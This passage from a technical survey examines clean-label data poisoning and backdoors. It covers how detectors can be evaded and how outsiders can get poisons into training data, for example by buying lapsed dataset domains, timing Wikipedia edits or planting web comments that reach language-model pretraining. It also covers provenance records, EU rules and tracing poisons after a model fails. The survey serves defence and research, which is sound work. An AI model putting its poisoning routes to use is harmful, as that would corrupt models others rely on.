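Their attacks were also not clean-label, since an expert might well have rejected some of the labels. The attacks targeted linear models and aimed to increase overall error. A clean-label attacker has to evade the filter while keeping each image believable, which leaves fewer options. But planned evasion is also a risk for neural networks. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack designed to keep poisons from separating from clean images in feature space, which defeats screens that rely on that separation.

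### Telling a trigger from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these images tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats on. Some people do photograph cats in hats, so a dataset like this could arise without an attacker.

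A backdoor can exist in data that nobody has tampered with. In ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network classify it as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, antlers make networks more likely to predict "deer". A program that examines only the dataset can't tell whether such a feature got there by accident or by design, because the data is identical in both cases. Every detector therefore has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack.

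| Method | What it assumes | Poisons that break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poisons lie far out in the direction in which their class varies most | A few poisons in a class with varied backgrounds |
| Activation clustering | Poisons form a separate, smaller group | Poisons spread among ordinary images |
| Deep k-NN | Poisons lie among images of another class | Gradient-matching poisons that stay in their own class |
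| Early-loss scanning | Networks learn poisons sooner than clean images | Targeted poisons that have no trigger |
| META-SIFT | A model trained on clean images predicts poisons badly | Genuine images chosen by an attacker |
| SAGE | Undiscovered poisons resemble the verified ones | Poisons made deliberately different from one another |

*SAGE* acknowledges the weakness in the last row and leaves testing such attacks to future work. It also didn't test what happens if one of the verified clean images is really a poison.

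Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own objection by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, which an attacker could not avoid without a disadvantage. They measure a feature's strength by how much a network's predictions for images with the feature change when the training set gains one more such image. If g(k) is the network's average output on images with the feature after training on k of them, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k). A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because g must rise from a low value without poisons to a high value with all of them. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

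To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and worked out how much each training image affected the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's predictions, and usually removed the top 10% of images. In eight experiments, four of them clean-label, accuracy on images with the trigger recovered to within about one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. The defense lowered clean accuracy by between one and just over three points.

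The assumption failed at first in one of the eight experiments. There were so many poisoned images that half of them were enough to teach the network the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples instead of halves fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know the poison rate wouldn't know which sample size to use. The method is meant for backdoors, where many images share a trigger, and the experiments didn't include targeted attacks. If the strongest feature is a natural one, such as the tennis ball, the method will remove genuine photographs that the network needs.

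## How could an outsider get chosen examples into a training set?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers add the poisons to their own copy of the dataset. An outsider can't edit the victim's copy, so they have to put the examples somewhere that the victim, or a supplier the victim trusts, will collect them.

| Route | What the outsider controls | What limits the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that web crawlers collect | Everything on their own pages, including captions | They can't tell which pages a crawler will copy or a filter will keep |
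| Lapsed web domains in a published dataset | The image at each address | The dataset's captions or labels stay as they were |
| Publicly editable sites | The text of a page until someone reverts it | Editors undo changes that look wrong |
| Contributor platforms | The files they submit | Moderators may reject files, and others may label them |
| Purchased data | All the files they sell, and often the labels | They have to become a supplier, or get data to one |
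| Shared public datasets | Whatever they get in before publication | The maintainers choose what to include |

A clean-label attacker doesn't need access to the labelling process on any of these routes, because whoever labels the examples will assign the labels the attack needs. Someone who posts only carefully chosen, unaltered photographs can use the same routes, although an outsider usually can't remove other people's images or set the order of training.

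### Buying lapsed domains

The largest image datasets are usually distributed as lists of web addresses, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a website's owner has stopped paying for its domain name by then, someone else can buy the name and choose what image each address at that domain returns.

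Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in 2022, found the expired ones that were for sale, and ranked them by price per image. For each dataset, $60 a year or less would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, a similar list. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M.

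Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. But new datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

These domains are useful to an attacker only if people still download the images. To check whether people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted only visitors who requested nearly all of a dataset's images on those domains, to exclude ordinary web crawlers. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they sent back an error message each time instead.

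Carlini and colleagues also told the maintainers, and six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The researchers added a hash-checking option to the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. COYO-700M is not among the six, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes either.

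### Is 0.01% enough?

*SAGE* cites the 0.01% figure as evidence that poisoning is practical, but its own experiments on CIFAR-10 use a poison rate a hundred times higher. Gradient matching and Checkerboard worked well at 0.04% to 0.05%, which is four or five times the rate $60 would have bought, though $1,000 would have been enough. Even a single Checkerboard image, well below 0.01% of the training set, usually worked. The comparison is rough because all these experiments used datasets far smaller than LAION-400M.

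The attacker can also concentrate on one subject, because the captions are public and can be searched for lapsed addresses whose captions mention it. Carlini and colleagues did this on their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing addresses that would have cost $1,000 in total and replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They then trained a model that matches images with text, and it gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

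This shows how much an attacker can do by controlling only the images, but not how many correctly captioned poisons would be needed. Carlini and colleagues point out that poisons in uncurated datasets don't have to look harmless, and an attacker who can't change a caption can still make it wrong by replacing the image.

A poisoned image can also spread beyond the dataset it was placed in. LAION-2B-en, which lists more than two billion images, is the source of several smaller collections, and people download those more often than the full list.

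### Editing pages and posting comments

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so people who train models use the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the page stays in that copy permanently. Because the copying follows a regular schedule, an attacker can try to time edits to be live at that moment. From past edits and copies, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have got them into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

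Timing matters less to an attacker whose additions are accurate, because editors have little reason to remove them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed defences, such as delaying each copy until editors have reviewed it, could miss changes that affect a model but look valid to a person.

Public comment sections reach far more websites, but give the attacker less control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the planting by replacing existing comments in stored copies. The estimate has three parts:

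- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training collection. The attacker can't choose which pages get through, but may not need many, since some attacks on language models work with a few hundred documents. Advertisements didn't work as a route because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

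### Nightshade

The best-known clean-label tool outside research is *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a program that artists use to make small changes to their pictures before posting them. Image generators learn from captioned images that developers collect from the web, often without permission. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and matches its caption, but in the generator's feature space it is close to images of cats. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. The method is similar to feature collision, with captions in place of class labels.

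Image generators train on hundreds of millions of images, but only a small fraction of those concern any one subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker therefore only has to counter the influence of clean images of the chosen subject and closely related ones.

The researchers tested the method on four generators, training one from scratch on a million images and updating three existing models with 100,000 new ones. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make 70% to 80% of the pictures show the wrong thing, and 200 raised this above 84%. Putting dog captions on cat pictures took 500 to 1,000 images. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". When they poisoned 250 subjects at once, with 100 images each, the generator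 got worse at everything. But that took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far larger share than artists could expect to reach.

For the generator trained from scratch, 100 poisons made up 0.01% of the training set, the same share of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought. The number of poisons needed to attack a subject grew in proportion to the amount of clean data on it, and averaged about 2% of that amount. This generator was trained on only about 2,260 relevant images per subject, so it took about 45 poisons. The three existing models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 per subject. If the same proportion holds at that size, poisoning one subject from the start would take about 20,000 images. Poisoning a later update is much easier because there are fewer new clean images.

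Shan and colleagues also tried something close to a label audit. Developers often use software to score how well each caption fits its image, then discard the worst pairs. At a setting that wrongly removed 10% of clean pairs, this filter caught 89% of the cat pictures with dog captions but only 47% of the Nightshade images, and removing those lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. The researchers then replaced all the captions with new ones written by another program. That program often described the altered dog as a dog, which is the caption the attack relies on, and the success rate fell by less than six points.

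### Removing the alterations

Later researchers had more success. Because anyone can download Nightshade, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) could run it on pictures to produce as many examples as they needed. In *LightShed*, they used these examples to train a program to recognise the alterations and subtract them. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any unaltered ones. This approach suits a popular public tool, but defenders would have no such examples if an attacker kept the method private.

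Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, needed no examples. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short request to remove noise. This defeated six kinds of protection, and it worked better than LightShed against one that artists use to stop models copying their style. They did not test Nightshade. A developer would have to process every picture in a training set, because the method removes alterations without first finding them.

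Pleimling and colleagues note that artists get only one chance to protect a picture. Once someone has copied it, the artist can't replace the alteration in that copy with a stronger one, while the methods for removing it keep improving. An attacker whose poisons are already online has the same disadvantage if the developer cleans the data.

### What has happened outside laboratories

There appears to be no confirmed case of a clean-label attack changing the behaviour of a deployed model. Nightshade comes closest, since its users deliberately publish poisoned images with correct captions. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, and by mid-2025 it and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge. But download counts don't measure how many altered images ended up in a training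 set, and no developer seems to have reported a model damaged by them.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains for poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owner and now returned different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, and it was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but there they had only numerical summaries of the original images to compare against, and they inspected only a sample of the domains with changes. A poisoned image that stayed close to the original could have escaped that search. Because clean-label poisons are hard to detect, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

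Cruder material from outsiders has reached the places where developers collect data. Pravda is a network of websites that publishes Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 of its English-language items in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These texts are misleading rather than accurate, and their presence in the archive doesn't show that a particular model trained on them.

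Some apparent cases of poisoning don't involve training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who posted a made-up article about tech reporters eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is too fast for a new round of training, so the chatbots probably found the page through a web search.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is an open attempt to damage AI models. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, and Futurism reported an insider's claim that they work for major US AI companies. The organisers ask website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to code with logic errors. This isn't a clean-label attack, because a competent reviewer who read the code closely would reject much of it.

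In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found invented facts, broken logic or similar defects in 66.5% of the code samples from the campaign's service. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also found 564 documents in Common Crawl from the poisoning service and tarpits they traced. Tarpits are programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page had got into FineWeb, a published training dataset. They don't report any effect on a model.

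The filters check the form of the code, not whether it works. Where they are the only check, an attacker gains little by making every example correct, which may be one reason the known cases are all cruder than a clean-label attack.

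## What can records of where data came from catch?

When an attacker buys a lapsed domain and puts an altered frog photograph at an old address, the picture looks like any other frog, but its history is different. Data provenance is the record of that history. For each training item, it should answer four questions:

1. Who supplied it?
2. When did they supply it?
3. Has it changed since then?
4. What processing did it go through before training?

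The record for a frog photograph might show that it came from a stock-photo agency on 3 March, that the file hasn't changed since, and that the photograph was cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. A computer can check whether the file has changed if someone recorded its original state. The other details are only as reliable as the person or program that recorded them. Even if every detail is true, the record doesn't reveal why someone took, altered or chose the photograph.

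### Hashes

Some dataset maintainers now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A user who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

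This check stops the lapsed-domain attack, because the domain's new owner can't make a different image match the old code. It also exposes tampering on a company's own server, provided the intruder can't also change the stored codes. But if the altered frog was already online when the maintainer collected it, the code was computed from the altered file, so every later download passes the check.

Maintainers need to compute each image's hash when they first collect it. Some of COYO-700M's images were already on expired domains when it was released, so hashes computed that day could have matched an attacker's files instead of the originals.

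A hash also identifies only an exact file. If a website recompresses its pictures, their hashes change, and users who discard mismatches lose harmless images. Hash matching misses near-copies too. NIST lists an incident in which attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one kind of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Each sample has its own hash, so a list of known hashes would not connect them.

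### Signatures and content credentials

A digital signature connects a file to a signer. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made from that file with the matching private key. A certificate from a trusted authority ties the public key to a named person or organisation.

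Content credentials are signed records of where a picture or other media file came from and how it was edited. Under the standard from C2PA, an industry coalition, a camera or editing program attaches this record to the file. If someone then changes a picture's pixels without signing it again, the check fails. An attacker can avoid this by deleting the record, leaving a picture with no credentials. A company could refuse all pictures without credentials, but it would also lose the harmless ones whose owners never added any.

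An attacker can also sign poisoned data. If an artist alters a drawing with Nightshade and then attaches content credentials, the credentials accurately record who made the drawing and when, but they don't show what the artist intended. Selection-only poisoning is even easier to sign, because every photograph can come straight from a camera with its credentials intact.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends content credentials. It quotes a warning that these credentials can't by themselves show whether content is "true". But checking for truth wouldn't catch a clean-label poison anyway, because the picture labelled "frog" does show a frog.

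### Documentation and processing logs

Dataset documentation describes a collection as a whole. One common format, the datasheet, covers why someone made the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected, processed and distributed it. This can warn users about accidental patterns. For example, anyone who reads that the RVL-CDIP pages came from litigation could expect to find litigation codes on them. Users can also test the documentation's claims. If it describes the images as a random sample of a larger archive, they can compare the images with that archive. But a datasheet for 50,000 images would still be accurate if 25 of them were poisoned.

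Documentation can also be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their methods sections contradicted this. It recommends that anyone who merges or re-annotates existing datasets disclose the full chain of origin.

Processing logs record what happened to each item after it arrived. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. If someone crops or flips an image for permanent use, the image gets a new entry. Before each training run, the company verifies the database's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails. Such a log could expose an employee who altered images between cropping and training.

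A company can even use a log to catch one kind of selection-only poisoning. In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker tampers with the software that chooses the order of the images. If the company fixes the starting number of its random number generator in advance, it can work out what the order should have been and compare that with the log. This works only if the log comes from software the attacker doesn't control.

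*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches and updates a training run used. These would be useful to a company that pays someone else to train its model. The paper describes such verification as "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A proof that training used a batch exactly as recorded is valid even if the batch contains poisoned examples.

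### Vetting suppliers and capping their share

The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data is free from known compromised data. An honest supplier can sign this and still unknowingly deliver clean-label poisons. Vetting suppliers makes it harder for a stranger to sell data under a false name, and it gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. This helps less when the supplier gathers images from the web or from thousands of contributors, because the buyer has vetted only the supplier and not the original sources.

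A cap limits how much of the dataset may come from one source. If an attack needs a share p of the data and the cap is c, the attacker needs p/c identities, rounded up. For example, an attack that needs 1% of the data can get past a cap of 0.1% with ten identities. A cap is worth little without vetting, because ten free accounts are easy to set up, whereas ten companies that pass the buyer's checks are expensive.

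Some attacks need so little data that no practical cap on each source's contribution would stop them. Checkerboard worked on CIFAR-10 with only 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set, and usually worked with just one. To keep every source below 20 images, the company would need more than 2,500 sources.

Capping each supplier's share of each class is more useful than capping its share of the whole dataset. Checkerboard's 520 poisons for the ImageNet classes were only 0.4% of the data, so one supplier could have provided them all under a 1% cap on the dataset, but they were 40% of the attacker's class. A 5% cap on each class would have allowed 65 images per supplier, so the attacker would have needed eight identities to provide all 520.

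The company also has to decide what counts as a source. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that public speech datasets and public video datasets each contained a total of nearly a million hours from internet videos, mostly on YouTube. The next most common sources supplied less than 100,000 hours. A tight cap on YouTube as a single source would discard most of this material. A cap on each uploader would keep it, but an attacker could get around that cap by opening more accounts.

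NSA doesn't propose caps, but it suggests a related rule for web data, which is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites or post a picture that other people copy. Clean-label poisons could well spread by copying, because people who like a picture of a frog may repost it without knowing that anyone altered it. The rule would also discard every legitimate photograph that exists in only one place.

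### A vendor that supplies 1% of the images

Suppose a company has a dataset of 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000. One vendor supplied 500 of them, all of frogs, which make up 1% of the dataset and 10% of the frog class. The company records the vendor's name, the delivery date and a hash of every file, and it keeps the vendor's signature on the delivery and a signed log of all later processing. An attacker wants to get 25 altered frog images, all correctly labelled, into the training set.

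| How the poisons get in | What the records show |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces 25 files after delivery | 25 hashes no longer match |
| An impostor sends a delivery in the vendor's name | The signature fails, unless the impostor has stolen the vendor's key |
| An employee alters 25 images after cropping | The altered images have no valid log entry, unless the employee can sign one |
| The vendor alters 25 images before delivery | Nothing wrong |
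| The vendor unknowingly buys 25 altered images from a photographer | Nothing wrong, and the company's record ends at the vendor |
| The vendor delivers 500 genuine images chosen to mislead the model | Nothing wrong |

In the last three cases, the records are complete and accurate, and the poisons go into training. A 5% cap on each class wouldn't help much either, because it would cut the vendor's delivery to 250 frog images, which is still ten times as many as the attacker needs.

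The records do make other checks easier. An expert who can't examine 50,000 images closely might manage 500 from a vendor the company has reason to doubt. Knowing which vendor supplied the images will also be useful if the model malfunctions later.

Statistical screening might also find rare poisons more easily if each vendor's images are screened separately. The 25 poisons are 0.5% of all the frogs but 5% of this vendor's frogs. For spectral signatures, the proof by Tran and colleagues requires poisoned and clean images to be about 35σ apart at 0.5%, but only 11σ apart at 5%. The benefit of separate screening is an inference from their theorem, and they did not test it. If the vendor altered all 500 frogs, the delivery would contain no clean images for comparison. The whole delivery might differ noticeably from the other frogs, but so might an honest vendor's photographs taken with an unusual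 camera.

### How complete the records are

Few public datasets have records nearly as good as this company's. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, has carried out the largest public audits. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets used to adapt language models. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share datasets and code, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Of the licences that Hugging Face did list, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's creators had chosen, and many of those were too permissive.

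Tracing licences by hand reduced the share that were unspecified from more than 72% to 30%, so much of the missing information existed somewhere. A licence isn't a security record, but people who repackage a dataset without keeping track of its owner's terms probably haven't kept track of who handled each file either. It was also hard to tell when the text was written, so Mahari and colleagues used the dataset's publication date, which gives only the latest possible date.

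The second audit covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. By volume, 21% of the text had a dataset licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the text came from at least one source with such a restriction. Among text datasets generated by AI models, the most common entry for the model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%, which doesn't identify the exact model that supplied the data.

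Newer measurements also show that these records are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% listed the model's training datasets and about 30% listed the model it was built from. In a separate sample of 3,338 datasets, 35% had no README, the file that normally describes what a dataset contains.

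*VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, scored four well-known public datasets against its own criteria. They averaged 29% overall and 8% on provenance. Three of the four had no record of where each annotation came from, so a hospital couldn't use the data to find out who had marked a particular tumour. The low scores are partly a result of the method, since the datasets' creators had no such standard to follow.

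An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, might make such gaps easier to see. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generates these lists from model-level information on Hugging Face, including the names of datasets and the model's starting point. It leaves missing fields empty because the gaps are part of what it measures. Even a complete list would only name a poisoned dataset, without showing which images inside it were poisoned.

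### Why web data is so expensive to trace

Longpre and colleagues traced each dataset back to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and academic papers. They call this work "onerous", and they did it only for whole datasets, not for individual items. At one minute per image, establishing the origin of every image in LAION-400M would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work. The obstacle is human labor rather than computing, since a 256-bit hash for every image would take up only about 13 gigabytes.

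Automation can fill some gaps, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that AI models asked to infer missing provenance may invent it. Developers also have reasons not to keep or publish good records. Mahari and colleagues mention that attributing data at this scale takes effort and that growing attention to copyright makes disclosing sources risky.

When a maintainer publishes a list of chosen images, users can compare later downloads with the images the maintainer saw. NSA acknowledges a further problem with web crawls, which is that a crawler copies whatever is on a page that day, so there is no approved original to hash. A page may also change completely between visits for ordinary reasons, so a large change isn't evidence of an attack. NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid it until some infrastructure for trust exists.

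### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences, so it sets no requirements for organisations. It discusses clean-label poisoning and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Its suggestions include access controls, removal of suspicious data, and mechanisms that attest to a dataset's origin and integrity.

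In its advice on attacks that reduce overall accuracy, NIST puts this attestation after the cleaning. The attestation can then show that nobody has changed the dataset since, but the dataset still contains any poisons that the cleaning missed. NIST also describes work by Severi and colleagues on malware classifiers, where spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label backdoors. An organisation could therefore follow all of these suggestions and still attest to a poisoned dataset.

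The NSA guidance, from May 2025, is more practical, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. An organisation that followed it would catch files that someone had replaced or altered after collection, and the anomaly detection it recommends might catch some clean-label poisons. For sites such as Wikipedia, the NSA adopts Carlini and colleagues' proposal to delay each copy until editors have reviewed it, and admits the same weakness against subtle edits.

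The NSA's advice on monitoring suits cruder attacks. It says that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from drift (gradual change in the inputs), and that abrupt, dramatic changes suggest an attacker. A targeted clean-label attack causes neither kind of change, because accuracy on everything except the target stays almost the same.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on training data did not yet apply in December 2026. They cover high-risk systems, such as tools employers use to assess job applicants and safety components in medical devices. The rules for many of these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted in June and published in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated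 products. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to its category generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, requires providers to manage the collection, origin, labeling and cleaning of their data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. A provider trying to comply would look for wrong labels and missing groups of people. A clean-label poison is not an error in this sense, and 25 extra frog images don't make a dataset unrepresentative. The article doesn't mention poisoning, but its requirement on the origin of data would give companies a reason to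 keep the records that the audits found missing. Checking for representativeness might also reveal selection-only poisoning if the attacker skewed a large part of the data.

Poisoning comes under a different provision. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. This covers clean-label attacks because it applies to manipulation whether or not the labels are correct. But it doesn't specify any measures or how well they must work. A provider could check hashes, restrict access and run an outlier filter, and still miss every poisoned example in the vendor's delivery. The article also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". A vendor under contract has permission to supply data, though presumably not to change how the model behaves, so a court might have to decide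 whether the phrase covers such a vendor.

The Omnibus also updates the rule on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The list doesn't name datasets, though a dataset might count as a component. Most things published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the rule may not help with shared public datasets.

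Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, on the EU market have had to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may leave out information they can't reasonably recover if they explain the gap.

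The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the largest public datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by how much content came from each, but not individual items or the exact mix of sources. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, won't check whether a developer used a particular piece of content. Developers can describe private third-party datasets in general terms unless their use is already public, so the summary might not name a vendor like the one in the example. A small website with a few hundred altered pictures could also easily fall outside the top 10%.

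## Can poisoned examples be traced after a model misbehaves?

Suppose the frog vendor's 25 altered images passed every check, and the finished classifier now labels one photograph of an airplane "frog". The company now has an example of the harm, which it lacked before training. An investigator can use the misclassified input, the wrong answer, the model and its training data to try to find the training examples that caused the error. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) call this the poison traceback problem in *Poison Forensics*. Source records can then show who supplied those examples, or where in the company's own systems someone added them.

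Screening before training looks for anything unusual, whereas a traceback looks for the cause of one known event. A traceback also has to be more precise, because a false positive could lead a company to accuse an innocent supplier.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The most direct approach would be to delete one training image, retrain, check the airplane again, and repeat this for all 50,000 images. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang used to build their early attack on the dog-and-fish classifier, estimate the result without retraining:

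change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g_targetᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, g_z is the gradient for the deleted image z, and g_target is the gradient for the airplane with its wrong label, "frog". H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. If the result is large and positive, deleting the image would make "frog" a less likely answer, so the image probably contributed to the error.

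The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and that deleting one image changes the parameters only slightly. These assumptions are reasonable if the victim retrains only the last layer, but they don't hold as well for a whole deep network. H also has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so in practice the software has to approximate it.

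When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace BadNets poisons on CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged images that were poisons) and recall (the share of poisons flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

One proposed explanation for the low accuracy is that poisons work as a group. The BadNets attack used about 5,000 poisoned images, and if one were removed, the network would still learn the trigger from the rest. Each image's influence is therefore close to zero, even though together they cause the error. Khaddaj and colleagues had the same problem when they measured the strength of a very common trigger.

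Newer estimates have had mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several on a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which had a trigger and an altered response. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly at finding the poisoned examples, which closely resembled the clean ones. The paper's own method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, found them with nearly 100% precision. So individual examples can sometimes be traced, though the altered responses in this test gave the method more to detect than a clean-label attack would.

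### Ruling out innocent data

Shan and colleagues avoid measuring single images. They look for large groups that had nothing to do with the error and discard them until only the poisons are left:

1. Estimate how each training image affects the model. The program compares the network's output for the image with a "no knowledge" answer, which gives every class the same probability. It then computes the gradient of that difference for the last layer's parameters.
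2. Split the images into two clusters, so that images with similar gradients are together.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model that has forgotten it. To do this, train the copy to give the "no knowledge" answer on that cluster and the usual answers on all other training images.
4. Give the misclassified input to the copy. If the wrong answer is at least as likely as before, discard the cluster as innocent.
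5. Split the remaining images again, and repeat until the program can't discard any more.

Removing the influence of unpoisoned images from the model leaves poisons as a larger share of the data that still affects it, so the wrong answer should become more likely. Removing the influence of the poisons should make it much less likely. The table shows the probability the model gave to the wrong answer on CIFAR-10, converted from the average losses in the paper.

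| Model | BadNets | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 54% |
| After forgetting an innocent cluster | 98% | 68% |
| After forgetting a poisoned cluster | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The difference is so large that a rough imitation of forgetting is enough. Clean-label poisons take longer to isolate because their gradients place them between groups of clean images rather than far from them. The program needed an average of 10.7 rounds for bullseye polytope, compared with 3.2 for BadNets.

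### Accuracy and cost

Shan and colleagues tested three dirty-label and three clean-label attacks, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. On the dirty-label attacks, precision was at least 99.1% and recall at least 97.1%. The clean-label results were almost as good. The malware attack in the table is a clean-label backdoor that makes a classifier accept malicious programs as harmless.

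| Clean-label attack | Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Bullseye polytope | ImageNet | 99.3 | 97.4 | 202 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 21 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.9 | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 99.2 | 98.2 | 58 |

These times are for a machine with a single GPU, where even the ImageNet runs took less than three and a half hours. The method is this fast partly because it examines only the last layer, and for large models only a random 1% of that layer's weights.

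Screening methods did much worse on the same incidents. Deep k-NN had a precision between 36% and 58% on the two image attacks, and spectral signatures had a precision of 2.1% on the malware backdoor. The traceback's main advantage is probably that it uses the misclassified input, which those methods don't.

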